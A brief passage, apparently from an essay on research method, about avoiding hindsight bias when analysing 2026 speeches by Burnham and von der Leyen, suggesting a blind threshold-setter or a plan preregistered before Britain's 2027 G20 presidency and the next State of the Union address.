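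Researchers can no longer apply this procedure cleanly to the 2026 speeches, because anyone choosing a threshold now already knows roughly what Burnham and von der Leyen said. They can reduce the problem by having someone who has not read the speeches choose the threshold. A better test would be to publish a plan before Britain's G20 presidency and von der Leyen's next State of the Union address, both in 2027, and then apply it to what Britain and the EU say and do.
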